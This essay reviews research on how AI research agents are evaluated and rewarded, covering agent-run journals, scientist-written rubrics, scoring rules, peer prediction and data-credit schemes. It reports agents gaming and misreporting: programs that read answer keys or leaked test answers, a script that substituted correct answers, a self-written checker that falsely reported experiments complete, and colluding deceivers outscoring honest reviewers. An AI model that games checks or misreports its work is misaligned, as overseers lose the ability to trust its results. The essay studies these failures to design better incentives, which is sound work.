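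These abstracts also cast doubt on the blind comparison. The Gemini models rated the agents' papers two points higher than the human papers on whether claims matched the evidence, yet many of the agents' abstracts made a basic error of this kind.

### What reviewers miss until they run the code

In the study's final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. When the referees ran out of credits, the editor agent read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One submission's program looked up the answer key, another's prompt supplied the functions the model was meant to discover, and the third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

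After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

The journal's text-only referees objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions had such a flaw, an objection would raise the probability that a particular paper had it from 50% to only 52%. The corrected versions described the limitation, but the referees could not distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. If payment depended on these reviews, authors would gain almost nothing by correcting a flaw and explaining what they had done.

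The reviews were more valuable as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. The tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). A platform that tested only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of the overturned conclusions. A platform could sensibly collect criticisms from the text, which takes little computing time, then use more computing time to test them and base the score on the results.

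This finding also weakens the blind comparison, whose judges read only text. The same study tested 21 text-only judge configurations on papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed this simple check. The two-point lead in rigour may partly reflect how thoroughly the agents described their methods, whether or not the code did what the papers claimed.

Developers test some automated reviewers against human decisions on papers, but those decisions are unreliable, so a reviewer could predict them well and still be poor at detecting errors. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that the reviewer built into The AI Scientist, a system that writes papers, predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69% on older papers and 66% on papers from 2025, compared with 50% for chance. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference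 sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Running the code catches errors that reading misses, but it can't show that the author interpreted the results correctly. When agents recomputed main findings from saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But some agents plotted thousands of errors caused by usage limits on a model and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement, and rerunning their analysis would have produced the same graph.

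### Research judged by a scientist's own criteria

Judging becomes easier when an expert decides in advance what a good answer must contain. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and require only computation. Each scientist also listed the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed criteria from these answers, and the scientists made 112 edits.

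Nine agents worked on each problem and produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents knew the conditions and had no time limit. If one stopped early, the researchers could restart it up to five times. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission on three sets of criteria: integrity (whether readers could trust the reported work), completeness (whether all the required material was present) and sufficiency (whether the research met the scientist's conditions for success).

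| Set of criteria | Submissions that passed every check | Submissions that passed at least 90% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |

The evaluation covered 135 submissions, 15 from each of nine agents. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. None of the other six agents' submissions did. No submission passed all three sets of checks.

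Of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a paper that didn't match its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not finished. Some of these failures look like carelessness, although Lee and colleagues call the failing submissions "not honest". In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments and left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews.

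A single missed condition was enough to fail a submission on sufficiency, so the zero doesn't mean that every scientific result was worthless. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientists' research targets, which leaves 52 without that fault. Most submissions lacked required records, such as a plan written before the tests, and 120 broke requirements about method. With only 15 attempts, an agent that succeeded 18% of the time would still fail every one about one time in 20.

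None of these 135 submissions was fully valid, so a platform that paid only for fully valid work would have paid nothing for them. The agents still differed in the share of individual checks they passed. On the scientists' requirements for the research and its materials, that share ranged from 44% for GLM-5.3 to 84% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-performing agent, so it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the opinions of the original scientists, who read papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge and the scientists agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. But these papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this check can't rule out that the judge favoured its own papers.

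Agreement was lower on scientific quality and impact. The criteria covered about 75% of the scientists' comments on these, and the judge's verdict matched the scientist's in 64% of the covered cases. Detailed criteria can evidently establish whether work meets a stated minimum, but they are less reliable for judging its importance.

### Poor research without cheating

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can do poor research without apparently trying to cheat. The Princeton-led team took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One asked how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when new tabular data differ from what a model can handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time to answer each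 question. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned promising directions after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

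Neither agent ran out of money. One had used just over a third of its budget for model use, and the other about 40%, although the instructions encouraged them to spend the rest. More computing time would probably not have helped. Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent's longer runs produced better papers than its shorter ones, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which presents a test called ResearchArena, also concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck. Inference credits may therefore keep an agent working without improving its work.

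The researchers read the code and logs and found no significant gaming. The agents tended to begin with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence was poor. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes similar problems in an earlier system, which failed in three of its four research projects. The recurring problems included declaring success too early and poor scientific taste. A heavier penalty for cheating would not have fixed the two Princeton papers, because their flaws did not come from cheating.

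The result from Kirgis and colleagues appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown*, in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity checks on all 15 problems. But Kirgis and colleagues looked only for hidden or misrepresented work that made a conclusion more compelling, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted discrepancies that gave the agent no advantage. Agents may often report their work inaccurately without trying to improve their results. Kirgis and colleagues also had only two main runs, too few to show that this model rarely games its score.

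Feedback from automated reviewers made the agents' papers more cautious at the expense of other qualities. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they kept the flawed designs. One expert found the result so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. An agent rewarded for answering every criticism would have the same reason to add a caveat instead of running a better experiment.

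The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* concludes that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. A platform should therefore choose the judges itself, because authors who can choose will tend to cite the one that rates their work most favorably.

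Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, acknowledges that some of the researchers are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar problems, so a fault in the original software is less likely to be the cause.

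### Many ideas, few of them distinct

An agent can also produce a large number of ideas that are mostly the same. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues generated 4,000 research ideas with a language model and found that only about 5%, or 200, were distinct. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed, but a simple calculation shows what such repetition would mean for a platform. If a model draws at random from $N$ equally likely ideas, the expected number of distinct ideas after $n$ draws is

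$$D = N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

If there were 200 equally likely ideas, the first 400 draws would produce about 173 of them, and the next 3,600 would add only 27. Real ideas are not equally likely, so rare ones would keep appearing for longer, but a platform that paid for each submission would still spend most of its money on repeats.

Newer evidence concerns how narrow and how novel the ideas are, which is related to duplication but doesn't measure it directly. Times Higher Education quotes the 936-agent study as finding that, without human direction, agents clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Lee and colleagues cite later work by Si and colleagues in which the apparent novelty of model-generated ideas largely disappeared once somebody carried them out. Neither these results nor the 5% figure can show whether the models of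 2026 repeat themselves less.

Using more agents doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas, since many of them run on the same few models. Twenty operators could each submit the same idea in good faith, and a judge that compared each submission only with the published literature might give all twenty full marks for novelty. Comparing submissions with one another would catch the repeats, and paying less for each additional copy would give operators a reason to try different models or starting points.

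Publishing scores can make the repetition worse. In controlled trials within the 936-agent study, showing agents one another's scores made them cluster around an early leader instead of exploring. A public ranking may help agents improve a known method, but it can reduce the variety of methods they try. A platform meant to produce new hypotheses could hide the scores until each agent has committed to a direction.

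### Incentives or ability?

Better incentives can correct a weakness only if agents are able to do better, and there are signs that they can be more rigorous. The first laboratory's procedure accounted for the whole advantage in the blind comparison, and about half of the major criticisms led to decisive tests once somebody ran them. This suggests that a platform could improve rigour by changing its requirements, without waiting for better models. The evidence is not conclusive, because the first laboratory may have differed from the others in more than its procedure.

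Better models matter too. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the full integrity check 11 times and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol six times, with the same task and criteria. The platform's incentives can't explain that difference. It could come from greater ability or from training that rewarded more accurate reporting, but the scores alone don't show which.

The Princeton team's incentives are unlikely to explain the unspent budgets, since the agents gained nothing by saving money. The agents may have misjudged time and cost, or learned in training to finish quickly. A test could give the same agent the same problem under two rules, one that accepts a paper at any time and one that returns it until the agent has run a fixed set of experiments. If the second rule produced better papers, the main problem would be stopping too soon. If it produced only more experiments of the same quality,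 the agent's judgement would be the more likely cause.

The lack of novelty is harder to explain. The 936-agent study favoured questions that small models and runnable code could settle, so the set-up may have encouraged modest ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the McNamara fallacy, the habit of valuing only what is easy to measure, influences which problems get chosen, which would make incentives one cause. They also argue that the text used to train language models leaves out much of the practical knowledge of laboratories, including what has failed, which would limit the models' ability. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't establish how much each cause contributes.

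One experiment could separate the two. An agent would write 100 proposals on each of several problems and choose one to submit, first under a score that ignored novelty and then under a score that rewarded it. Experts would rate all the proposals without knowing which ones the agent had chosen. If the agent wrote good new ideas but submitted them only under the second score, the incentive would explain much of the weakness. If it never submitted them, either it could not recognise them or it was not responding to the reward. A separate program that chose proposals using the novelty score could distinguish these last two cases, which matters because rewards offered in a prompt often have little effect.

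If the 100 proposals contained no good new ideas, a score that only selected among the agent's proposals could not help. This conclusion requires a large sample. If each proposal independently had a 2% chance of being good and new, 20 proposals would include at least one such idea only a third of the time, while 100 would do so 87% of the time. Duplicates reduce these chances, because a hundred versions of five ideas amount to only five attempts. Even if the sample contained no good new ideas, training might still help, since a model can learn to produce ideas that it doesn't produce now.

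## How can a hypothesis be scored before anyone knows whether it is true?

A platform can ask an agent to state a probability for a new hypothesis, which a hidden split cannot score because nobody holds the answer yet. The agent that posted the peptide on Beach.science could have stated a 60% chance that the peptide would keep MDM2 and p53 apart in a specified laboratory test. The platform would record the number and score it once somebody had run the test. The method works only if an agent whose own analysis supports 60% does best by reporting 60%.

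Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The quadratic rule is the simplest:

$$S = 1-(y-r)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reported probability, and $y$ is 1 if the hypothesis passes its test and 0 if it fails. An agent that believes the probability is $p$ expects

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

The reported probability $r$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $r=p$. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 therefore expects a score of 0.76 from reporting 0.6 and 0.67 from reporting 0.9. Under Traxia's formula, which adds claimed confidence to the score whatever happens later, reporting 0.9 would score higher.

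The middle term causes a different problem. An agent that is 99% sure of a hypothesis expects a score of 0.99, so agents that choose their own hypotheses do best with near-certainties. A platform can correct this by first asking a panel of other models for a forecast $b$, then rewarding the agent only for the amount by which its score beats the panel's. An honest agent then expects a reward of $(p-b)^2$. This is zero for a claim that the agent and the panel both put at 99%, and 0.25 for one that the agent puts at 60% and the panel at 10%. The rule still doesn't measure importance, so a surprising result about a trivial question scores just as well. Because penalties stated in a prompt did little to change how models answered, a proper rule would probably have to act through operators and training.

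### Why a single prize brings exaggeration back

Suppose ten agents all believe a hypothesis has a 0.6 probability of passing, and the platform gives one prize to the best forecaster, breaking ties at random. If they all report 0.6, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one agent reports 0.61, it wins whenever the hypothesis passes, which is 60% of the time. A second agent can then report 0.59 and win the other 40%. The eight honest agents never win, even though honest reporting maximises their expected score under a proper scoring rule.

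Human forecasters do misreport their beliefs to win competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes a contestant who "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) credits Lichtendahl and Winkler with first showing, in 2007, that forecasters exaggerate to win. Asking more questions reduces the distortion only in some cases. The 2024 paper finds consistent misreporting in larger contests too, but also conditions under which reports stay close to the truth.

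A lottery can restore honesty. With $n$ agents and scores between 0 and 1, the platform can give agent $i$ a winning chance of

$$\frac{1 + s_i - \bar s_{-i}}{n}$$

where $s_i$ is its own score and $\bar s_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. The chance rises in proportion to the agent's score, so maximising one maximises the other. But the incentive to work hard is weak. In a field of ten, an agent that beats the average by 0.1 raises its chance from 10% to only 11%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that forecasters may then simply enter the community's median. It adds that a lottery fails if a high rank is worth more to them than the money, particularly as they can choose which results to publicise.

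The platform could also drop the contest and pay each agent according to its own score. Organisers of human contests avoid this partly because one large prize attracts more attention. That advantage matters less when the agents' operators will accept many small payments.

### Who pays for the test, and how long do agents wait?

Under deferred payment, the platform scores a forecast only after a test has settled it. A replication bounty pays whoever runs that test. The bounty should be the same whether the claim passes or fails, since otherwise the tester would profit more from one result than the other. There appears to be no published trial of such bounties with research agents, so what follows is mostly arithmetic and theory.

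Authors are unlikely to pay to test their own hypotheses. An agent that produces candidate molecules for three cents each will not commission a $3,000 experiment on each one. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a public body that wants the result and subsidises part of the agent's testing cost. If a platform with $60,000 and 1,000 hypotheses paid the full $3,000 per test, it could test 20 of them.

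How the platform chooses the 20 hypotheses to test affects what agents report. If it tests only hypotheses that agents rate at 0.8 or more, an agent that believes its hypothesis has a 0.6 probability of being true earns nothing by reporting 0.6 but can expect 0.72 points by reporting 0.8. Choosing at random removes this incentive to exaggerate. Each hypothesis then has a 2% chance of being tested, and the platform can pay 50 times as much per point for those it tests, which keeps the expected payment the same as if it tested them all at the original rate. The platform can also favour promising hypotheses, as long as every hypothesis has some chance of being tested and the platform divides each payment by that chance. The drawback is that 98% of agents receive nothing, however good their forecasts.

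Some hypotheses are never tested because a test would cost more than anyone will pay, take decades, or require an instrument that doesn't exist. If only tested hypotheses earn money, operators will steer their agents towards questions that a computer can settle within a week. Testing duplicate hypotheses separately wastes the budget, so the platform should group them before it pays for a test.

The platform also has to define success in advance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated the tests of 274 published claims, and 151 (55.1%) again gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The study also compared thirteen ways of judging success, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The choice of definition alone could therefore determine whether an agent is rewarded. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a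 society of language-model agents that recorded its claims and the versions of its rules on a public ledger, and refuted one of its own predictions under fixed rules.

Delayed payment is the biggest problem for agents that fund their work from their earnings. An agent with $20 that spends $0.40 per hypothesis runs out of money after 50, even if the platform will owe it $100 next year. Paying in instalments would help, but it could reward false hypotheses that look good early on.

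Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out how to avoid this. They measure evidence with an e-process, a running number that starts low and grows as results favour the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the number averages at most 1 whenever the agent chooses to stop, and its chance of ever reaching a level $a$ is at most $1/a$. Suppose it costs an agent $C$ to take part, and the platform pays $r_j$ when the evidence first reaches $a_j$. An agent with a false hypothesis cannot profit on average if

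$$\sum_j \frac{r_j}{a_j} \le C.$$

With a cost of $10, the platform could pay $16, $4 and $8 at evidence levels 2, 4 and 8, or $2, $4 and $64. Both schedules use up the $10 allowance. The first pays the agent more at the lowest level, while the second pays far more in total for a hypothesis that reaches the top level ($70 against $28).

The guarantee is a theorem, not an experimental result, and it assumes the data are genuine. It also limits what cheap work can earn. If an agent spends $0.40 on a hypothesis and somebody else pays for the experiment, $C$ is $0.40, and the second schedule can pay at most $2.80. A larger reward would require an entry fee.

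### How well can anyone forecast a replication?

If forecasts were accurate enough, a platform could base payment on them and skip most of the tests. The best evidence on forecast accuracy comes from replications of published studies, above all from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers and sampled 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), a summary from the Population Association of America, describes human experts as reasonably accurate at forecasting which claims would replicate.

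Some of the forecasts came from prediction markets, where traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if a claim replicates. A price of $0.60 then implies a 60% chance of replication. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) finds that market prices were highly predictive of the outcomes but too optimistic, and that a purely statistical predictor was better calibrated.

Markets that include software traders have done less well. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues describe markets they ran on 30 SCORE claims in 2023 with 97 researchers. Some markets had only software traders, some only people, and some both. The software traders were simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models. The mean squared errors of the final prices are given below. Lower is better, and a forecast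 of 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Market | 15 claims that all three markets priced | All 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.262 | 0.249 |
| People and software | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| People only | 0.244 | not run |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets match or beat software-only markets in most fields. This holds for average error, but none of the markets did much better than a coin flip. The software-only market priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. With so few claims, the differences between the markets could easily be due to chance. Several markets also had participants who never traded.

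Newer automated forecasters have improved. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, on 132 claims, but the best model from each of 15 teams did in the second, on 130 claims. However, picking each team's best model after the fact makes the second-round result look better. In the first round, teams could enter up to three sets of forecasts, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results Round 2 Opportunity*.

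Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* that SCORE's automated systems roughly matched the spread of human judgements but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), concluded more favourably that large language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Both results may be right, because predicting what an experiment will find is a different task from spotting which published findings are flukes.

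About half of the published claims replicated, but perhaps one new drug candidate in fifty works. A forecaster that gave every candidate a 2% chance would have a squared error of about 0.02. That is much lower than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but the forecasts would be useless for choosing candidates. A platform should therefore compare its forecasters' scores with the score from always forecasting the base rate for that kind of hypothesis. If the market price determines authors' rewards, the platform should also keep them from trading on their own work, since they could buy contracts to push the price up.

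### Scoring opinions when no test is coming

If a hypothesis cannot be tested early, the platform can only ask reviewers for opinions and needs a way to reward honest ones. Peer prediction rewards a reviewer according to how well its answer helps predict another reviewer's answer.

Suppose reviewers judge hypotheses "plausible" or "implausible". Honest reviewers choose each answer half the time, and any two of them agree on 80% of hypotheses. Before the platform sees reviewer A's answer, it estimates a 50% chance that reviewer B will say "plausible". If A says "plausible", the platform raises this to 80%. It then divides the new probability of B's actual answer by the old one and pays A the natural logarithm of the result. A gets $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ if B agrees and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ if B doesn't.

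If A and B are both honest, A's expected score is $0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 = 0.19$. If B is honest but A reports the opposite of its opinion, A's expected score is −0.64, and if A says "plausible" every time without reading, it is −0.22.

If every reviewer says "plausible" every time and the platform updates its probabilities to match, A's answer no longer improves the platform's prediction, so everyone scores 0. That is worse than the 0.19 for honest reviewing, but no single reviewer can gain by becoming honest while the others keep saying "plausible". If the platform still uses the old probabilities, each reviewer scores 0.47, more than they would by being honest. A simpler scheme that gave 1 point for every agreement would be worse still, because reviewers who always said "plausible" would always score 1, while honest reviewers would average 0.8.

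The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require the platform to know any of these probabilities. Each reviewer gives an answer and also forecasts how common each answer will be. A reviewer who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the actual share of reviewers who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is the share this reviewer forecast, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of all the forecasts for $k$. The first part rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. The second part penalises bad forecasts, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily.

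Suppose 40% of reviewers say "plausible", but every reviewer had forecast 20%. Those who said "plausible" get $\ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69$ from the first part of the score, and those who said "implausible" get $\ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$. The inaccurate forecast lowers everyone's score by $0.10\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the total is 0.64 for "plausible" and −0.34 for "implausible".

Honesty raises a reviewer's expected score because the reviewer's own opinion is evidence about other people's. A reviewer who finds a hypothesis plausible has reason to think others will too, and so expects "plausible" to be more common than the group predicts. This holds only if the group is large, starts from the same beliefs and does not coordinate its answers. If everyone says "plausible" and forecasts 100%, everyone scores 0. In the example, honest reviewers average 0.05 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. When $\alpha$ is 1,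 the scores always add up to zero, so the group gains nothing from being honest.

Another difficulty is that many of a research platform's reviewers may run on the same model. Suppose two copies of a model agree 95% of the time because they share the same training and therefore the same mistakes. In the peer prediction example, each copy would earn 0.49 instead of 0.19, although together they provide little more than one opinion. The platform would therefore reward the least independent reviews most. It could compare only reviewers with different models and operators, but models trained on much the same text may still share errors.

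### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions, mostly from school, university and professional exams. To score answers without using the correct ones, a small language model, called the expert, estimated how much one model's answer helped to predict another's.

In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model that produced these scores had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better as a training signal than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge. A weak expert can help because it cannot answer the question itself and has to rely on what the other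 models write, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more than it would hurt a stronger expert's.

Other results are less encouraging. With a 500-million-parameter expert, scores on individual answers had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for an LLM judge of the same size. Across topics, average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics and biology (about 0.8), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56).

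Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a smaller expert, two deceivers still scored worse, and the results for three were mixed. An operator who controlled half the reviewers on a platform might therefore get higher scores for dishonest reviews than the other reviewers get for honest ones.

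*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes a related method, which rewards several models for agreeing in their judgements and gives another model an incentive to produce answers that the majority accepts. This could be risky for new hypotheses, because a correct one may look wrong to most reviewers. The experiments used only questions with known answers, so they don't show whether peer prediction can identify a good idea that nobody has tested.

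### Running many tests and submitting one

An agent can also game a score based on a real test by running many tests and submitting only the one that passed. The submitted result looks the same as an honest one. If a false hypothesis passes a test 5% of the time, an agent that tests 20 false hypotheses has a 64% chance of at least one pass.

Whether it pays to test a hypothesis known to be false depends on the reward as well as the threshold. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that approves 5% of ineffective drugs. A company that knows its drug is useless will still run the trial if approval is worth more than $200 million. At the same 5% rate, an agent that can run a computational test for $0.04 will profit on average from testing a false hypothesis if the reward is more than $0.80.

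A platform can respond by tightening the threshold. If the reward is $4 and a test costs $0.04, an agent that knows its hypothesis is false stops gaining from the test once fewer than 1% of false hypotheses pass. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows that such a critical threshold exists in a more general model, where agents are unsure whether their product works. The paper also checks the model's predictions against data on drug approvals. A stricter threshold rejects more true hypotheses too, so a platform has reason not to tighten it far past the critical point.

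Another option is to let agents choose from a menu of contracts. Suppose an agent can pay $0.50 to receive $2 if its hypothesis passes, or pay $2 to receive $5. The first contract is worth taking if the chance of passing is above 25%, and the second is better above 50%. The platform can then infer from the agent's choice roughly how likely the agent thinks its hypothesis is to pass. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) presents menus of this kind, in which the choice also determines how strictly the platform tests the hypothesis.

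All of these defences depend on the platform seeing every test. An agent that can run tests privately pays only for computing time until it gets a pass, and then enters the contract. The platform should therefore run the deciding test itself on new data, or accept only tests that the agent registered before running them.

### A threshold that depends on past results

In *Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Drew Nguyen, Alireza Fallah and Michael Jordan study a model in which a platform commits to a testing threshold that depends on an agent's earlier results. The agent decides how much effort to put into each project and whether to submit it. The platform sees which submissions pass but not their true quality. Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan show that the prospect of future tests can still make agents work harder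 and hold back weak projects. One rule they analyse is a timeout, which temporarily bars an agent from testing.

In a two-round example with invented numbers, a pass earns $4 and submitting is free. Good hypotheses pass 80% of the time and bad ones 25%. The agent can tell which kind each hypothesis is. Without effort, 20% of its hypotheses are good, and spending $1 on effort raises this to 60%.

With the same rule in both rounds, a good hypothesis is worth $3.20 and a bad one $1.00. Effort raises the expected reward by $0.4 \times (3.20 - 1.00) = \$0.88$, which is less than the effort costs, so the agent makes no effort and submits everything. It expects to earn $1.44 per round, and more than half of the hypotheses that pass are bad.

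Now suppose that an agent whose submission fails in the first round cannot take part in the second.

| First-round choice | Expected reward over both rounds, same rule | Expected reward over both rounds, with timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a good hypothesis | $4.64 | $4.35 |
| Submit a bad hypothesis | $2.44 | $1.36 |
| Submit nothing | $1.44 | $1.44 |

With the timeout, holding back a bad hypothesis pays better than submitting it. Effort now adds $0.4 \times (4.35 - 1.44) = \$1.16$, which is more than the $1 it costs, so the agent makes the effort and submits only good hypotheses. This happens even though the platform still cannot see quality directly and has not made the first test stricter.

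In the second round the agent has no later round to lose, so it goes back to making no effort and submitting everything. Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan avoid this problem by also analysing timeouts in a setting with no final round. Even then, a timeout only works if the agent values future rounds enough. In the example, the agent still submits the bad hypothesis if a dollar in the second round is worth less than about 93 cents to it in the first. An agent that is about to run out of money may well value later money that little. The timeout also punishes bad luck, since one good hypothesis in five fails and the agent then loses its next round. It doesn't deter an operator who can open a new account.

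## How should agents that collect and clean data be paid?

Data curation involves little of the waiting that makes hypotheses hard to pay for, but it is harder to price. Curated data arrives in thousands of small pieces, and the value of each depends on what the platform already holds and how it will be used. A hundred records from a rarely studied protein family may improve a model a great deal, while the next ten thousand from a well-studied family add almost nothing.

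### Paying for volume, acceptance or improvement

The simplest rule is to pay a fixed sum per item, and the easiest way to game it is to submit many items. An agent can copy public records, or generate plausible ones, faster than anyone can read them. A careless agent also loses very little pay. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports simulations in which, when every record earned the same, a contributor who corrupted some of its labels still received 98% of what it would have earned honestly.

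A platform can instead pay only for items that pass a check. The easiest way for an agent to earn more is then to take a record that passed, change a word or a decimal place, and submit it again. Payment per accepted item also draws agents towards easy work, as it did in Ganesan's planet search. In data cleaning, an agent could fix a thousand spelling mistakes in the time it takes to resolve one doubtful label. An operator with two accounts could also plant errors with one and correct them with the other.

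The third rule is to pay for improvements in a model's accuracy. The platform trains a model with and without the new data and pays for the difference, so copies and spelling corrections earn little. The easiest way to game this rule is to supply records that resemble the test cases. Hiding the test data helps, but every payment reveals something about it, just as a leaderboard score does. The rule is also expensive, because each payment requires more training, and it can fail to reward useful work. For example, correcting a database that biologists consult by hand may be valuable even if no model becomes more accurate.

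### Dividing the credit

A platform that pays for improvement still has to divide the money among contributors. One method is to divide it by leave-one-out value, which is the accuracy the model loses when the platform removes only that contributor's data.

Suppose agents A and B hold identical data that adds 6 points of accuracy, and C holds separate data that adds 4, for a total of 10. Removing C's data lowers accuracy by 4 points, so C's leave-one-out value is 4. Removing only A's or only B's data changes nothing, because the other agent has the same records. A and B therefore earn nothing under leave-one-out payment, although removing both would lower accuracy by 6 points.

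The Shapley value avoids this by imagining that contributors arrive one at a time. It credits each with the accuracy it adds on arrival, then averages over every possible order. A arrives before B in half the orders and adds 6 points. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 3. B's is also 3, and C's is 4 because C adds 4 points whenever it arrives. The payments add up to exactly 10. With $n$ contributors, the general formula is

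$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all contributors, $S$ is a set that doesn't include contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy gained from the data in $S$. Twenty contributors form more than a million such sets, and each one needs its own trained model. In practice, platforms would have to estimate the value from a sample of orders.

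Suppose B opens a second account and uploads the same data again. Three accounts now hold the 6-point data, and each arrives before the other two in a third of the orders, so each earns 2 points. B's total rises from 3 to 4 and A's falls to 2, although the copy doesn't improve the model. With $k$ accounts, B collects $6k/(k+1)$ points, approaching the full 6 as $k$ grows. Each new account adds less, with the second adding 1 point, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.3. If a point pays $10 and an account costs $4 to open, B stops at three accounts because a fourth would bring in only $3.

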